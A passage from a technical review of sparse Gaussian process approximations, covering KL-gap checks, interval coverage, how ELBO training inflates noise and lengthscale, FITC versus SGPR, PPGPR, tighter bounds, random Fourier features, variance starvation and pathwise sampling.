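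If the noise variance is 0.01 and the squared weights add up to 1, the shortfall is at most 0.01. This rules out a missed alarm like the one in the one-observation example. The limit is of little use if the noise variance is close to the signal variance, or if the inducing points are so close together that the weights become large. It no longer applies once an optimiser moves the points off the data.

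### Checking the gap on a given dataset

A user cannot tell from the theoretical rates whether a particular fit has enough inducing points. One common test is to add points until the ELBO stops rising. Burt and colleagues warn that this can stop too early, since the last point may have been badly placed or the ELBO may rise only after several more points are added.

A more reliable test uses an upper bound on the log marginal likelihood that Titsias derived in 2014:

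U = −½ yᵀ(Q + tI + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(Q + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π

Since log p(y) is at most U, the divergence is at most U − ELBO. U and the ELBO each take order NM² time to compute. In the earlier example with two observations and one inducing point, U is −1.75 and the ELBO is −24.43, so the divergence is at most 22.7 nats, compared with a true value of 20.3.

Numerical precision limits how small this gap can get. The usual jitter on k(Z, Z) is about 10⁻⁶, and Burt and colleagues report that it typically widens the gap by a few nats. They consider this effect very small, and for most purposes it is, but the variance guarantee only starts to apply at 0.1 nats. With a million observations and a noise variance of 0.01, reducing t/σ² to 0.01 nats would require an average unexplained variance of 10⁻¹⁰ per training input, ten thousand times smaller than the jitter. On large datasets, users will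 rarely be able to confirm this way that the variance is accurate, even when it is.

### Coverage of the true function

A variance close to the exact one can still be too small for the actual errors. *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression* (Travis and Ray, 2023) studies how often SGPR intervals contain the true function value at a given input. It proves that with the eigenvector inducing variables described above, the SGPR variance is at least the exact variance at every input.

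This is because the approximation effectively ignores part of the data. Weighting the observations by an eigenvector of K gives a measurement of the corresponding inducing variable plus independent noise. The measurements from the other N − M eigenvectors are independent of the inducing variables, so SGPR gets the exact posterior for u. It then predicts without using those other measurements, and discarding measurements cannot reduce a GP's variance.

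This argument fails for ordinary inducing points because each observation can contain a part of the function that SGPR leaves out when it computes q(u), as in the one-observation example. We therefore can't rely on the inequality for the inducing-point models that most people fit. Eigenvector variables are also slow to compute, taking time of order N²M according to Travis and Ray.

For their coverage results, Travis and Ray used Brownian motion as the prior, rescaled to suit functions of a chosen smoothness γ between 0 and 1. A function has smoothness α if its change over a distance h is at most a constant times h^α, so a lower α allows a rougher function. The training inputs were evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With enough inducing variables, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval behaves as follows as N grows:

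- If the true function is smoother than the prior (α > γ), coverage tends to 99.4%.
- If they are equally smooth, coverage depends on the function and can be close to zero.
- If the true function is rougher (α < γ), coverage tends to zero for some functions.

The figure is 99.4% because, for a smoother function, the bias of the posterior mean becomes negligible and its variance over repeated datasets is half the posterior variance. The intervals are therefore √2 times as wide as necessary.

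Travis and Ray also ran simulations with nominal 90% intervals at x = 0.5, where the true function |x − 0.5|^α has its sharpest point. They set all the priors for smoothness 0.5.

| Smoothness of the true function | N | M | Coverage, Brownian motion | Coverage, Matérn | Coverage, squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 178 | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 316 | 74% | 84% | 88% |
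| 0.3 | 500 | 244 | 25% | 47% | 71% |

The exact GP had the same coverage as SGPR in every case, to the nearest percentage point. The low coverage therefore comes from a prior too smooth for the function, and more inducing variables would not have helped. The squared exponential kernel behaved differently from the other two, and Travis and Ray advise caution in applying their conclusions to it.

They also show that good coverage does not require a small KL divergence. With a Brownian prior of smoothness 0.5 and a true function of smoothness 1, M must grow faster than N^0.75 for the coverage result to hold, but the divergence tends to infinity whenever M grows more slowly than N. The tests of the KL gap are therefore stricter than necessary for intervals at inputs like these.

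Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022) reached similar conclusions for whole functions in *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*. Their inducing variables are integrals of f against the eigenfunctions of the kernel, the continuous counterparts of the eigenvectors of K. They studied a ball of functions around the posterior mean, rather than an interval at each input. The ball holds a chosen share of the approximate posterior probability, say 95%. If the true function is at least as smooth as the prior, the ball (slightly enlarged in some cases) contains the true function with probability tending to 1, even when M is too small for accurate estimation.

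The approximation keeps the full prior variance of every eigenfunction it leaves out, so a small M does not cause overconfidence here. With too few variables, the ball still contains the function but is larger than it needs to be. To estimate a function of smoothness β in d dimensions at the best possible rate, M has to be at least of order N^(d/(d+2β)).

Nieman and colleagues tested this with 2,500 observations of a one-dimensional function with β = 0.5, for which the formula gives M = 50. For most of the methods they tried, the 95% bands were much too wide with 30 inducing variables and close to the exact ones with 60. These methods included ordinary inducing points, both evenly spaced and drawn from a determinantal point process. The inducing-point bands were about as wide as the exact ones at the inducing points and wider between them. The training inputs covered the whole interval, so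 no inducing point was far from the data.

### Where the test inputs lie

The coverage theorems have little bearing on unexplored regions. Travis and Ray fix an input strictly between 0 and 1 and let N grow, so the nearest training inputs get closer and closer to it. Their result is about interpolation in a region that keeps receiving data.

Nieman and colleagues measure distance between functions by the squared difference averaged over the distribution of the training inputs. If 0.01% of that distribution lies in some region and the mean there is wrong by 3, the region adds only 0.0009 to the average. Regions outside the distribution add nothing, so a ball can contain the true function by this measure even if every prediction in those regions is badly wrong.

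The variance bound from Burt and colleagues applies at any input, but it only compares the approximation with the exact posterior. Far from the data, coverage of the true function depends on whether the prior describes the function there, which cannot be determined from the training data.

### Data from new regions

The (log N)^D rate also assumes that new training inputs keep coming from the same distribution, so most of them fall in places that the inducing points already cover. If each batch instead comes from a new region of the same size, each batch needs about as many extra inducing points as the last, so M has to grow in proportion to the volume explored.

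With a fixed set of inducing points, the model would keep raising false alarms in each new region, no matter how much data it received from there. Moving existing points to the new region would leave the old data poorly represented.

Pescador-Barrios, Filippi and van der Wilk (2025), in *Adjusting Model Size in Continual Gaussian Processes*, developed VIPS, a method that chooses the number of inducing points, M, as data arrive, without storing earlier batches. VIPS keeps the old inducing points and the approximate posterior at those points, which summarises the earlier data. It then adds inputs from the new batch one at a time, each time taking the one with the largest unexplained prior variance. It stops when the gap between an upper bound and the ELBO is a small enough fraction of the model's advantage over a baseline that treats the observations as independent Gaussian noise. Both bounds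 are adapted to data that arrive in batches.

VIPS was first tried on three synthetic datasets of ten batches each. The number of inducing variables, M, grew linearly when every batch came from a new region and levelled off when all batches came from the same interval. In the third dataset, where most batches came from a narrow range and a few contained distant outliers, M grew only when the outliers arrived.

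Pescador-Barrios and colleagues sorted six standard regression datasets by their first input before splitting them into batches, so that later batches covered new parts of the input space. For each method, they looked for a single setting that kept the prediction error within 10% of the error of a GP trained on all the data at once. On the Bike dataset, VIPS needed 650 inducing points on average. A method that adds points according to their correlation with existing ones needed 1,964, and one based on conditional variance reached the limit of 7,000.

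VIPS needed more inducing points when the target was the negative log predictive density, which also depends on the variance. The number rose from 650 to 2,794 on Bike and from 57 to 509 on Naval. The two targets are not directly comparable, since 10% means something different for each score. Still, the increase suggests that a user who chooses M by prediction error alone may get poor variance estimates.

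VIPS guarantees that, if the hyperparameters do not change between batches, the KL divergence from the new approximation to the best one still reachable is at most the chosen threshold. The guarantee does not cover errors from earlier batches. The best reachable approximation inherits these errors, and VIPS cannot measure them because it no longer has the data.

The threshold is also too loose to guarantee an accurate variance. If the model gains 1 nat per observation over the baseline on a batch of 1,000, a 5% threshold allows a gap of 50 nats, but the variance guarantee requires a gap of 0.1 nats or less. Pescador-Barrios and colleagues made the threshold relative because a fixed tolerance of 1 nat might suit a small dataset but not a large one. A relative threshold is a sensible way to control prediction error with a reasonable amount of computation, but it does not guarantee an accurate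 variance in a region that the model has only just reached.

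## How training on the variational bound distorts noise and lengthscale

The guarantees based on KL divergence hold for fixed hyperparameters, but users usually choose the hyperparameters by maximising the ELBO. Write θ for the kernel parameters and noise variance together. Then

ELBO(θ) = log p(y | θ) − KL(θ).

A change in θ can raise the ELBO by explaining the data better or by making the exact posterior easier to approximate. The second effect biases θ away from the values that exact training would produce.

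Maximising the ELBO selects hyperparameters whose exact log marginal likelihood is at most KL(θ*) nats below its maximum, where θ* is the setting that attains that maximum. The bound holds because the ELBO at θ* is KL(θ*) below the maximum, the ELBO's own maximum is at least as high as its value at θ*, and the ELBO never exceeds the exact log marginal likelihood. KL(θ*) is negligible with enough inducing points, but can be hundreds of nats with too few.

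### Eight observations and one inducing point

This example reuses the group of eight observations in which every pair has a prior correlation of 0.25, with one inducing point at the centre, 1.1 lengthscales from each observation. The signal variance is fixed at 1, and the table gives averages over data drawn from the model with lengthscale 1 and noise variance 0.01. A large dataset made of many such groups, far apart and each with its own inducing point, would have roughly these values per group.

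| Lengthscale | Noise variance | Exact log marginal likelihood | KL divergence | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −10.90 | 528.43 | −539.33 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −12.46 | 0.99 | −13.45 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −11.25 | 0.45 | −11.71 |

The first row has the true hyperparameters. In the second, the noise variance maximises the ELBO at the true lengthscale and is 154 times too large. This change lowers the exact log marginal likelihood by only 1.6 nats but reduces the divergence by more than 500 nats.

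Tripling the lengthscale from 1 to 3 and refitting the noise raises the ELBO by another 1.7 nats. The inducing point's correlation with each observation rises from 0.55 to 0.93, so one point can nearly stand in for all eight. Even longer lengthscales raise the ELBO further, as long as the groups remain far apart.

Bauer and colleagues trace the excess noise to two terms of the bound. The matrix Q has rank at most M, so in at least N − M directions the only variance in the model Q + σ²I is the noise. In the seven such directions here, the data have variance 0.76, of which 0.75 comes from the function, but the bound treats all of it as noise. This misfit alone would make the best noise variance about 0.76. The trace term roughly doubles that, because it divides the unexplained prior variance by σ², so a larger σ² reduces the penalty.

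The doubling is easier to see in the SVGP form of the bound. For a given q(u), setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = (1/N) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − m_q(xᵢ))² + v_q(xᵢ)].

So the fitted noise variance is the mean squared residual plus the mean function variance at the training inputs. For an exact GP with the right hyperparameters, this estimate is correct. The posterior mean partly fits the noise in each observation, which makes the squared residuals smaller than the noise variance by exactly v(xᵢ) on average. But with too few inducing points, the part of the function they miss increases both the residuals and the function variance. In the example, the residuals contribute 0.72 and the function variance 0.82.

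### Effect on the warning

This example uses a GP with signal variance 1 and one observation. It compares the total predictive variance at the observation with the variance 2 input units away, which is two lengthscales when ℓ = 1.

| Noise variance | Lengthscale | Rise at distance 2 | Rise far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 50-fold | 51-fold |
| 0.01 | 3 | 19-fold | 51-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33-fold | 1.33-fold |
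| 1 | 3 | 1.12-fold | 1.33-fold |

With the larger noise variance, a 95% interval for a new observation is only 15% wider in unexplored regions than at the observed point. A longer lengthscale doesn't change this total increase, but the interval reaches its full width farther from the observed point. With both errors, the interval at distance 2 is only about 6% wider than at the observed point, which is hard to notice.

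More data near the first observation would slightly increase the rise in total variance away from the data. If data determine the function completely in one region, the total variance is σ² there and s² + σ² far away, so it can rise by a factor of at most 1 + s²/σ². For s² = 1 and σ² = 1, this limit is 2, however much data the user collects.

Inflating a constant noise variance changes any decision that depends on the width of the intervals, although it leaves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty the same. In the eight-observation example with the noise variance at 1.54, the total variance averages 2.36 at the observations and is 2.54 far from them. The intervals are therefore much too wide near the data, and the variance is only 8% higher far away. A test on held-out cases near the training data would show that the model is underconfident there, but would not reveal that the increase in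 variance that should mark unexplored regions has almost disappeared.

### SGPR and FITC err in opposite directions

FITC also trains on an approximate likelihood, but it tends to underestimate the noise. Bauer and colleagues compared FITC with SGPR on a one-dimensional dataset of 200 points widely used in papers on inducing points. On a subset of 100 points, the exact GP had a noise standard deviation of 0.274. They adjusted the hyperparameters and the number and positions of the inducing points by hand to find the best FITC objective. The resulting configuration had eight inducing points and a noise variance of practically zero, even though its mean curve missed many of the observations. SGPR with eight inducing points reproduced the exact GP's predictions almost perfectly.

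FITC can do this because its extra noise term, the prior variance not explained by u, is zero at an inducing point and grows with distance from it. The optimiser can put inducing points next to observations that happen to lie close to the mean curve and need little noise. Observations far from the curve get enough noise from the extra term. The constant σ² is then not needed to account for the scatter, and lowering it reduces the complexity penalty.

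Researchers usually take a small noise variance σ² as a sign that the model fits well, and methods that decide where to collect data use σ² to separate measurement noise from uncertainty about the function. Bauer and colleagues warn that neither use works with FITC, because part of what looks like uncertainty about the function is measurement noise, which more data would not remove.

The same extra noise can lead FITC to waste inducing points. With the hyperparameters fixed, adding an inducing point anywhere either improves the SGPR bound or leaves it unchanged. In FITC, adding a point always reduces the extra noise, which can make the objective worse. The optimiser can avoid this by moving one inducing point exactly onto another, since duplicates have the same effect as a single point. When Bauer and colleagues started both methods from 15 random positions, FITC ended with several points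 on top of each other, while SGPR spread them out and recovered the exact GP well.

They also started both methods at the exact solution, with one inducing point on each of 100 observations, where the negative log marginal likelihood was 33.89. SGPR stayed there, but FITC moved away, placing many of its inducing points on top of one another, and reached 28.39. This was a 5.5-nat improvement by FITC's own objective, but no exact GP with a squared exponential kernel scored that well on these data. A shortage of inducing points therefore doesn't fully explain why FITC departs from the exact posterior.

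SGPR's bias also becomes visible in higher dimensions. Bauer and colleagues drew 1,024 training points from a four-dimensional GP with noise variance 0.01 and varied the number of inducing points from 16 to 1,024. SGPR overestimated the noise when there were few inducing points, and its estimate steadily approached the exact value as more were added. FITC improved at first, then drastically underestimated the noise and predicted less well, and finally recovered as the inducing points filled the space. With many inducing points, a solution that scored better on FITC's objective still existed, but the optimiser no longer found it.

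### When the optimiser gives up on the function

SGPR training can fail more severely than expected from the bias in the bound. Bauer and colleagues used 40 inducing points to fit pumadyn32nm, a simulated robot-arm dataset with 7,168 training cases and 32 inputs, only four of which matter much.

| Method | Noise standard deviation | Test error (RMSE) | Objective per case (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
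| Exact GP on 2,048 cases | 0.196 | 0.209 | −0.099 |
| FITC | 0.004 | 0.212 | −0.145 |
| SGPR, random start | 1 | 0.979 | 1.419 |
| SGPR, hyperparameters frozen at first | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.151 |
| SGPR, started from the FITC solution | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.096 |

From a random start, SGPR fitted all the variation in the data as noise. Its objective of 1.419 equals the score, on data with variance 1, of a model that always predicts zero with variance 1. Such a model cannot be used to identify unexplored regions, because its total variance is the same everywhere. The failure came from the optimiser, which stopped at a poor local maximum, and not from the bound, which was far higher at the solution reached from FITC.

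Bui and colleagues seem to have run into the same failure on this dataset when they tested the model without their variance correction. The model had a test error of 1.00 and a log-likelihood of −1.42 both with and without the correction, the same scores as a constant prediction. Since the model had learned nothing in either case, the test gives little evidence about whether the correction matters.

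An exact GP fitted to a random subset, as in the first row of the table, is a useful check when training SGPR or SVGP. If the variational model's noise variance is several times larger than the exact GP's, the user can try more inducing points, several starting positions, or training for a period with the hyperparameters frozen. Bauer and colleagues still recommend SGPR over FITC, with attention to these optimisation problems.

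### Training for prediction instead of the posterior

The same imbalance appears on large datasets. *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors* (Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner, 2020) compared SVGP with several alternatives on twelve regression datasets with about 10,000 to 1.5 million training cases. On most of them, noise made up the larger part of SVGP's predictive variance. The paper also tested a version that replaces the distribution q(u) with a single best value of u, which sets S to zero. Its test log-likelihood was on average only 0.05 nats per case worse than SVGP's, so learning S improved this measure very little.

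Even an exact GP with plenty of data has a function variance far below the noise, so a large share of noise in the predictive variance is not in itself an error. But Wenger and colleagues also found that SVGP learns a higher noise level than the data-generating process has.

Jankowiak and colleagues blame the way the ELBO treats the two parts of the variance. For one observation, with error e = y − m_q(x), SVGP's objective contains

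log N(y; m_q(x), σ²) − v_q(x)/2σ².

Only σ² can account for a large error, while the function variance always counts as a penalty. At prediction time the two are simply added together. Their second and more successful method, the parametric predictive GP regressor (PPGPR), therefore trains on the density that the model will use for prediction,

log N(y; m_q(x), σ² + v_q(x)),

minus a KL term with an adjustable weight. For an error of 3 with σ² = 1, raising v_q from 0 to 8 lowers SVGP's term from −5.42 to −9.42, but raises PPGPR's from −5.42 to −2.52.

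This asymmetry cannot fully explain why the estimated noise becomes too large. With an inducing point at every training input and the best q(u), the SVGP objective equals the exact log marginal likelihood, so maximising it gives the exact GP's noise variance even though the penalty on v_q is still present. The estimate becomes too large when the inducing points cannot represent the function, or when the model itself is wrong, for example because the real noise varies with the input.

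The other remedy, variational FITC, applies variational inference to the FITC model. At each training input, the noise in the data-fit term is σ² plus the prior variance that u leaves unexplained. Unlike ordinary FITC, this version can train on small batches. It removes only part of the asymmetry, because the objective still penalizes uncertainty about u.

Jankowiak and colleagues ranked six methods on each dataset, and the table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best. OD-SVGP is a variant of SVGP that uses separate sets of inducing points for the mean and the variance, as does the version of PPGPR tested here.

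| Method | Negative log-likelihood | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| SVGP | 4.33 | 2.92 |
| OD-SVGP | 3.08 | 2.49 |
| Variational FITC | 2.20 | 4.35 |
| PPGPR | 1.17 | 2.12 |

PPGPR beat OD-SVGP, the strongest existing method, by an average of 0.35 nats per test case. It also had a better log-likelihood than an exact GP on most of the datasets where running an exact GP was feasible, which an approximation to the exact posterior would not normally achieve. The paper suggests that part of the gain comes from PPGPR's ability to represent noise that varies with the input.

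That ability also means PPGPR can count observation noise as function variance. Suppose a thousand repeated measurements at one input scatter with variance 1. An exact GP with the correct noise variance would give a function variance of about 0.001 there, because averaging so many measurements determines the function value precisely. Apart from the KL term, PPGPR's objective depends on the noise variance σ² and the function variance v_q only through their sum. A noise variance of 0.01 and a function variance of 0.99 therefore fit these data as well as the correct split does. If training produces that solution, a user who flags inputs with high function variance will flag the best-measured input in the dataset.

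Far from the inducing points, PPGPR's variance still returns to the prior variance, because it uses the same three-part formula as SVGP. An unexplored region can therefore have high variance, but so can a noisy region with plenty of data, and the model gives no reliable way to tell them apart. PPGPR's objective is also not a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and adding inducing points need not bring the model closer to the exact GP.

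The predictive mean can also get worse. One PPGPR variant has the same family of predictive distributions as SVGP and differs only in its objective. Among six methods, its average rank was 1.59 for log-likelihood, compared with 5.08 for SVGP, but it came last for RMSE, at 5.38, compared with 2.36 for SVGP. Jankowiak and colleagues explain that where the data are hard to fit, this model can raise the variance instead of improving the mean, so they preferred the variant with separate inducing points for the mean and variance.

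### Different lengthscales for the mean and the variance

Other researchers have kept variational inference and changed the distribution p(f|u), which SGPR and SVGP copy from the prior.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Gaussian Processes with Decoupled Conditionals*, changed the mean of p(f|u). They compute it with one lengthscale and the covariance with another, and learn both. A one-dimensional example with 100 training points shows the problem they wanted to solve:

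| Model | Inducing points | Lengthscale for the mean | Lengthscale for the covariance | Test negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVGP | 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Decoupled | 10 | 0.27 | 2.15 | −0.61 |
| SVGP | 100 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.90 |
| Decoupled | 100 | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.93 |

SVGP learned a lengthscale nearly three times as long with ten inducing points as with a hundred, which is the bias one would expect from the ELBO. Decoupling let the mean follow the function again and improved the test score by 1.2 nats.

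However, the decoupled model seems worse than the original at warning of missing data. The distance at which its variance rises depends on the covariance lengthscale, which increased from 0.85 to 2.15. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise-free observation at an inducing point, the function variance at a distance of 1 from that point is 1.00 for a lengthscale of 0.31, 0.75 for 0.85 and 0.19 for 2.15. The better test score came from a better mean, while the pressure towards a long lengthscale moved to the covariance, which is meant to show where data are missing.

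The decoupled model had a better test log-likelihood than SVGP on each of ten standard datasets, with gains ranging from 0.002 to 0.88 nats and averaging 0.23. Zhu and colleagues also ran PPGPR, which had a better log-likelihood than SVGP on all ten datasets but a worse RMSE on seven. This is consistent with the trade-off that Jankowiak and colleagues described.

Changing the mean adds a second KL term to the bound. This term penalises the difference between the new conditional distribution and the prior one. Zhu and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 in their main experiments and found that small weights, or even zero, usually worked best. With a weight below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Titsias (2025) points out in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* that the full term takes order N³ time to compute because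 it contains the inverse of K − Q.

### Tighter bounds

Titsias himself independently arrived at the change that Bui and colleagues made to p(f|u), which keeps its mean but shrinks its covariance. Once the observations are known, the exact covariance of f given u is

D^½ (I + D/σ²)⁻¹ D^½, where D = K − Q.

SGPR uses D, as if the matrix in the middle were the identity. The new method deletes the off-diagonal entries of I + D/σ² before inverting it, which gives the earlier factors σ²/(σ² + dᵢ), where dᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of D. The full bound is

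log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + dᵢ/σ²).

Since log(1 + a) is smaller than a for every positive a, the new bound is higher unless every dᵢ is zero. Computing it still takes order NM² time, and it works with small batches after a minor change to existing code.

The new penalty also pushes the noise variance upward much less strongly. For dᵢ = 0.75 and σ² = 0.01, the old penalty falls at a rate of 3,750 nats per unit of noise variance and the new one at 49. But the difference shrinks as σ² grows, and the new penalty does not change the misfit in the directions that Q cannot represent. In the eight-observation example, the best noise variance falls only from 1.54 to 1.26, and an unrestricted covariance gives 1.26 too. With the kernel fixed, changing the covariance alone could not bring the noise variance below 0.76, the minimum set by the misfit, because the misfit depends on the mean of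 p(f|u).

The measured effects are all in the same direction. Titsias fitted 40 points of the one-dimensional dataset with seven inducing points and obtained a noise variance closer to the exact GP's than SGPR did. Bui and colleagues used five inducing points on the same dataset and report that the noise fell from 0.126 to 0.115 and the kernel variance rose from 0.087 to 0.107. If the noise and kernel figures are both variances, the maximum increase in total variance goes from 1.69-fold to 1.93-fold. A follow-up, *Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2025), which uses blocks instead of single diagonal entries, also reports less noise and more kernel variance on small and larger datasets.

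Titsias then compared test log-likelihoods (higher is better) on three datasets with roughly 10,000 training cases each, where he could still run an exact GP.

| Method | Inducing points | Pol | Bike | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPR | 1,024 | 0.821 | 2.176 | −0.387 |
| New bound | 1,024 | 0.920 | 2.326 | −0.387 |
| SGPR | 2,048 | 0.958 | 2.337 | −0.387 |
| New bound | 2,048 | 0.998 | 2.511 | −0.387 |
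| Exact GP | – | 1.089 | 3.105 | −0.386 |

With 1,024 inducing points, the new bound closed 37% of the gap between SGPR and the exact GP on Pol and 16% on Bike. Doubling the number of inducing points closed slightly more of the gap on both datasets but took several times the computation. On Elevators, 1,024 inducing points were already enough, so there was no bias to correct.

On eight larger datasets, the improvement was mostly tiny. The test log-likelihood on Kin40k rose by 0.044 with 1,024 inducing points and by 0.049 with 2,048. On the other seven, it changed by at most 0.006, and in one case it fell slightly. Bui and colleagues found significant improvements on three of their eight datasets and equal or slightly better results on the rest. Since the modification adds almost no computation, there is little reason not to use it. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*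 (2026) extends it to models that predict several outputs.

Like Bui and colleagues, Titsias keeps the SGPR variance formula for predictions at new inputs, so training on the new bound can change the predicted uncertainty in unexplored regions only by changing the inducing points and hyperparameters.

None of these four groups measured the variance in unexplored regions. In their regression benchmarks they split each dataset at random, so the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. Zhu and colleagues came closest with three tasks in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's predictions and variance to choose the next input to try. The decoupled models found better solutions in all three tasks, which included planning a rover's path and designing a molecule. But the search method, TuRBO, stays close to the best inputs found so far. The score was also the quality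 of the solution, so a better mean could have produced the same gains with no improvement in the variance.

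## Other approximations: random features and computation-aware inference

Inducing-point methods such as SGPR keep the kernel and approximate the posterior. Another way to avoid the N × N matrix is to replace the kernel with one built from R functions φ₁(x), …, φ_R(x), called features, chosen so that

k(x, x′) ≈ φ(x)ᵀφ(x′),

where φ(x) is the vector of all R features at x. The unknown function is then a weighted sum of the features, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1. GP regression becomes ordinary linear regression with R unknown weights. If Φ holds the features of the N training inputs, one input per row, the function variance is

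v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹φ(x).

This takes order NR² time.

### Random Fourier features

The most popular features are cosines and sines with random frequencies. Terenin (2022), in *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-Making in Non-Euclidean Spaces*, derives them from Bochner's theorem, by which every continuous stationary kernel is an average of waves. In one dimension and with signal variance 1,

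k(x, x′) = E[cos(ω(x − x′))],

where ω is a random frequency. For a squared exponential kernel, ω is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ. Drawing R/2 frequencies and using √(2/R) cos(ωx) and √(2/R) sin(ωx) for each of them replaces this average with a sample average. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, at a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs. With 1,000 features, the approximate correlation between two distant inputs is typically about 0.03 above or below the correct value of zero.

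Random Fourier features can approximate the kernel well, but the posterior can still be badly wrong. Each feature is a cosine, which never decays, so its weight affects the function everywhere, and data in one region reduce the variance in all the others.

The smallest case has a single frequency, ω = 1, and so two features:

f(x) = a cos x + b sin x.

The prior variance is correctly 1 at every input. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and there are observations at 0 and π/2. The observation at 0 measures a, the one at π/2 measures b, and each weight then has posterior variance 0.0099. The function variance is therefore also 0.0099 at every input, however far from the data. At x = π, the model predicts the value observed at 0 with its sign reversed. If the function were drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, the average squared error there would be 2.0, about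 200 times the model's variance.

With more features, the same thing happens more gradually. The function variance, averaged over the whole input space, equals the average remaining variance of the R weights, because over a long range each squared feature averages 1/R and the products of different features average zero. If the data determine 900 of 1,000 directions in weight space, only about a tenth of the prior variance is left on average, including in regions with no data. An exact GP with a squared exponential kernel has infinitely many directions, so no finite dataset can determine them all.

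### Variance starvation

Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2018) called this problem variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. They drew a one-dimensional function from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, observed it only between −10 and 0.5, and fitted it with 1,000 random Fourier features. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations but had deteriorated with 1,000, and with 5,000 the variance was very small compared with the scale of the mean. A full GP given the same 5,000 observations made proper predictions.

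Their definition compares the variance with the mean because both become inaccurate away from the data. The features can only approximate the function, and fitting thousands of observations closely can require large weights. These weights produce large swings in the mean where no data constrain it.

According to Wang and colleagues, the problem becomes serious when the number of observations is close to or above the number of features. Their remedy divides the input space into regions and fits a local model in each, with more features than observations. However, having more features than observations does not rule the problem out. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) shows visible deterioration away from the data with 2,000 features and only 1,000 observations, and in an example by Terenin, ten observations were enough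 to cause it. The positions of the observations also matter, because if they all lie in a short interval, low-frequency cosines look nearly alike there and many directions stay undetermined.

Terenin considers the name misleading, because the same lack of capacity can also make error bars far too wide. Wilson and colleagues attribute the failure to nonstationarity. Fourier features represent stationary processes efficiently, but a posterior is usually not stationary, because its variance is low near the data and high elsewhere.

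### Adding back what the features miss

A simple correction works for some features. The Nyström method builds them from the kernel itself, using M of the training inputs. If Z is this subset, then

φ(x) = k(Z, Z)^(−½) k(Z, x),

and φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is the matrix Q from the inducing-point methods. With these features, the plain formula for v(x) is that of the subset of regressors, which gives almost no variance far from the data. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, use a corrected formula:

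v(x) = k(x, x) − φ(x)ᵀφ(x) + φ(x)ᵀ(I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹φ(x)

Together, the first two terms are the prior variance that the features cannot represent. Suppose there is one observation, Z contains only its input, and the kernel and noise are as in the two-feature example. At distance 1 from that input, the plain formula gives a variance of 0.004 and the corrected one gives 0.636, which is the exact value in this case.

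The corrected formula is the three-part SGPR variance in different notation, so it has the same errors as SGPR, although keeping Z on training inputs limits how far the variance can fall below the exact variance. Chowdhury and Gopalan also redraw Z as data arrive, including each training input with a probability proportional to its current approximate variance. Inputs in poorly covered regions are therefore more likely to be included in Z, and the number of features can grow with the data.

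The same correction has no effect on paired Fourier features. Since cos² + sin² = 1, φ(x)ᵀφ(x) already equals the prior variance k(x, x) at every input, and the added term is zero. The error is in the covariance between different inputs, which no term that depends on x alone can correct. Chowdhury and Gopalan keep the plain formula for their Fourier features, whose frequencies they choose by a numerical integration rule instead of at random. This approximates the kernel more accurately, but the number of features grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Ten frequencies per dimension gives 200,000 features in five dimensions.

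### Pathwise sampling

Wilson and colleagues' solution is to use Fourier features only for the prior, which they represent well, and the original kernel for the effect of the data. The method produces random functions from the posterior instead of a formula for the variance. It relies on Matheron's rule, which geostatisticians have used since the 1970s:

posterior sample(x) = f(x) + k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − f(X) − ε)

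Here f is a random function from the prior and ε is simulated measurement noise. The term in brackets is the difference between the real observations and those that f would have produced. The factor in front spreads this difference to other inputs according to the kernel. Far from the data, k(x, X) is zero, so the sample there equals f and has the full prior variance.

In practice, f comes from random features. Even the two features from the earlier example give a reasonable variance far from the observations at 0 and π/2:

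| Input | Two features only | Two features with exact update | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| π/4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| π | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance is still too small halfway between the observations, because the value of a single-frequency function is almost fixed there. Using more features corrects this. The average of the samples is the exact posterior mean whatever features represent the prior. For noise-free observations, Terenin, a co-author of the 2020 paper, proves that the error in the posterior covariance is at most a constant times the error in the prior covariance. The constant can become very large as data accumulate, but he argues that the bound becomes loose and the error often does not grow. He considers variance starvation largely resolved where pathwise sampling applies.

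The method was designed for speed. Drawing joint samples at many test inputs by the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of their number, whereas a pathwise sample is an ordinary function that users can evaluate wherever they like, in linear time. But the exact update still involves the N × N matrix. For large datasets, Wilson and colleagues replace it with an update based on inducing points:

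f(x) + k(x, Z)k(Z, Z)⁻¹(u − f(Z)),

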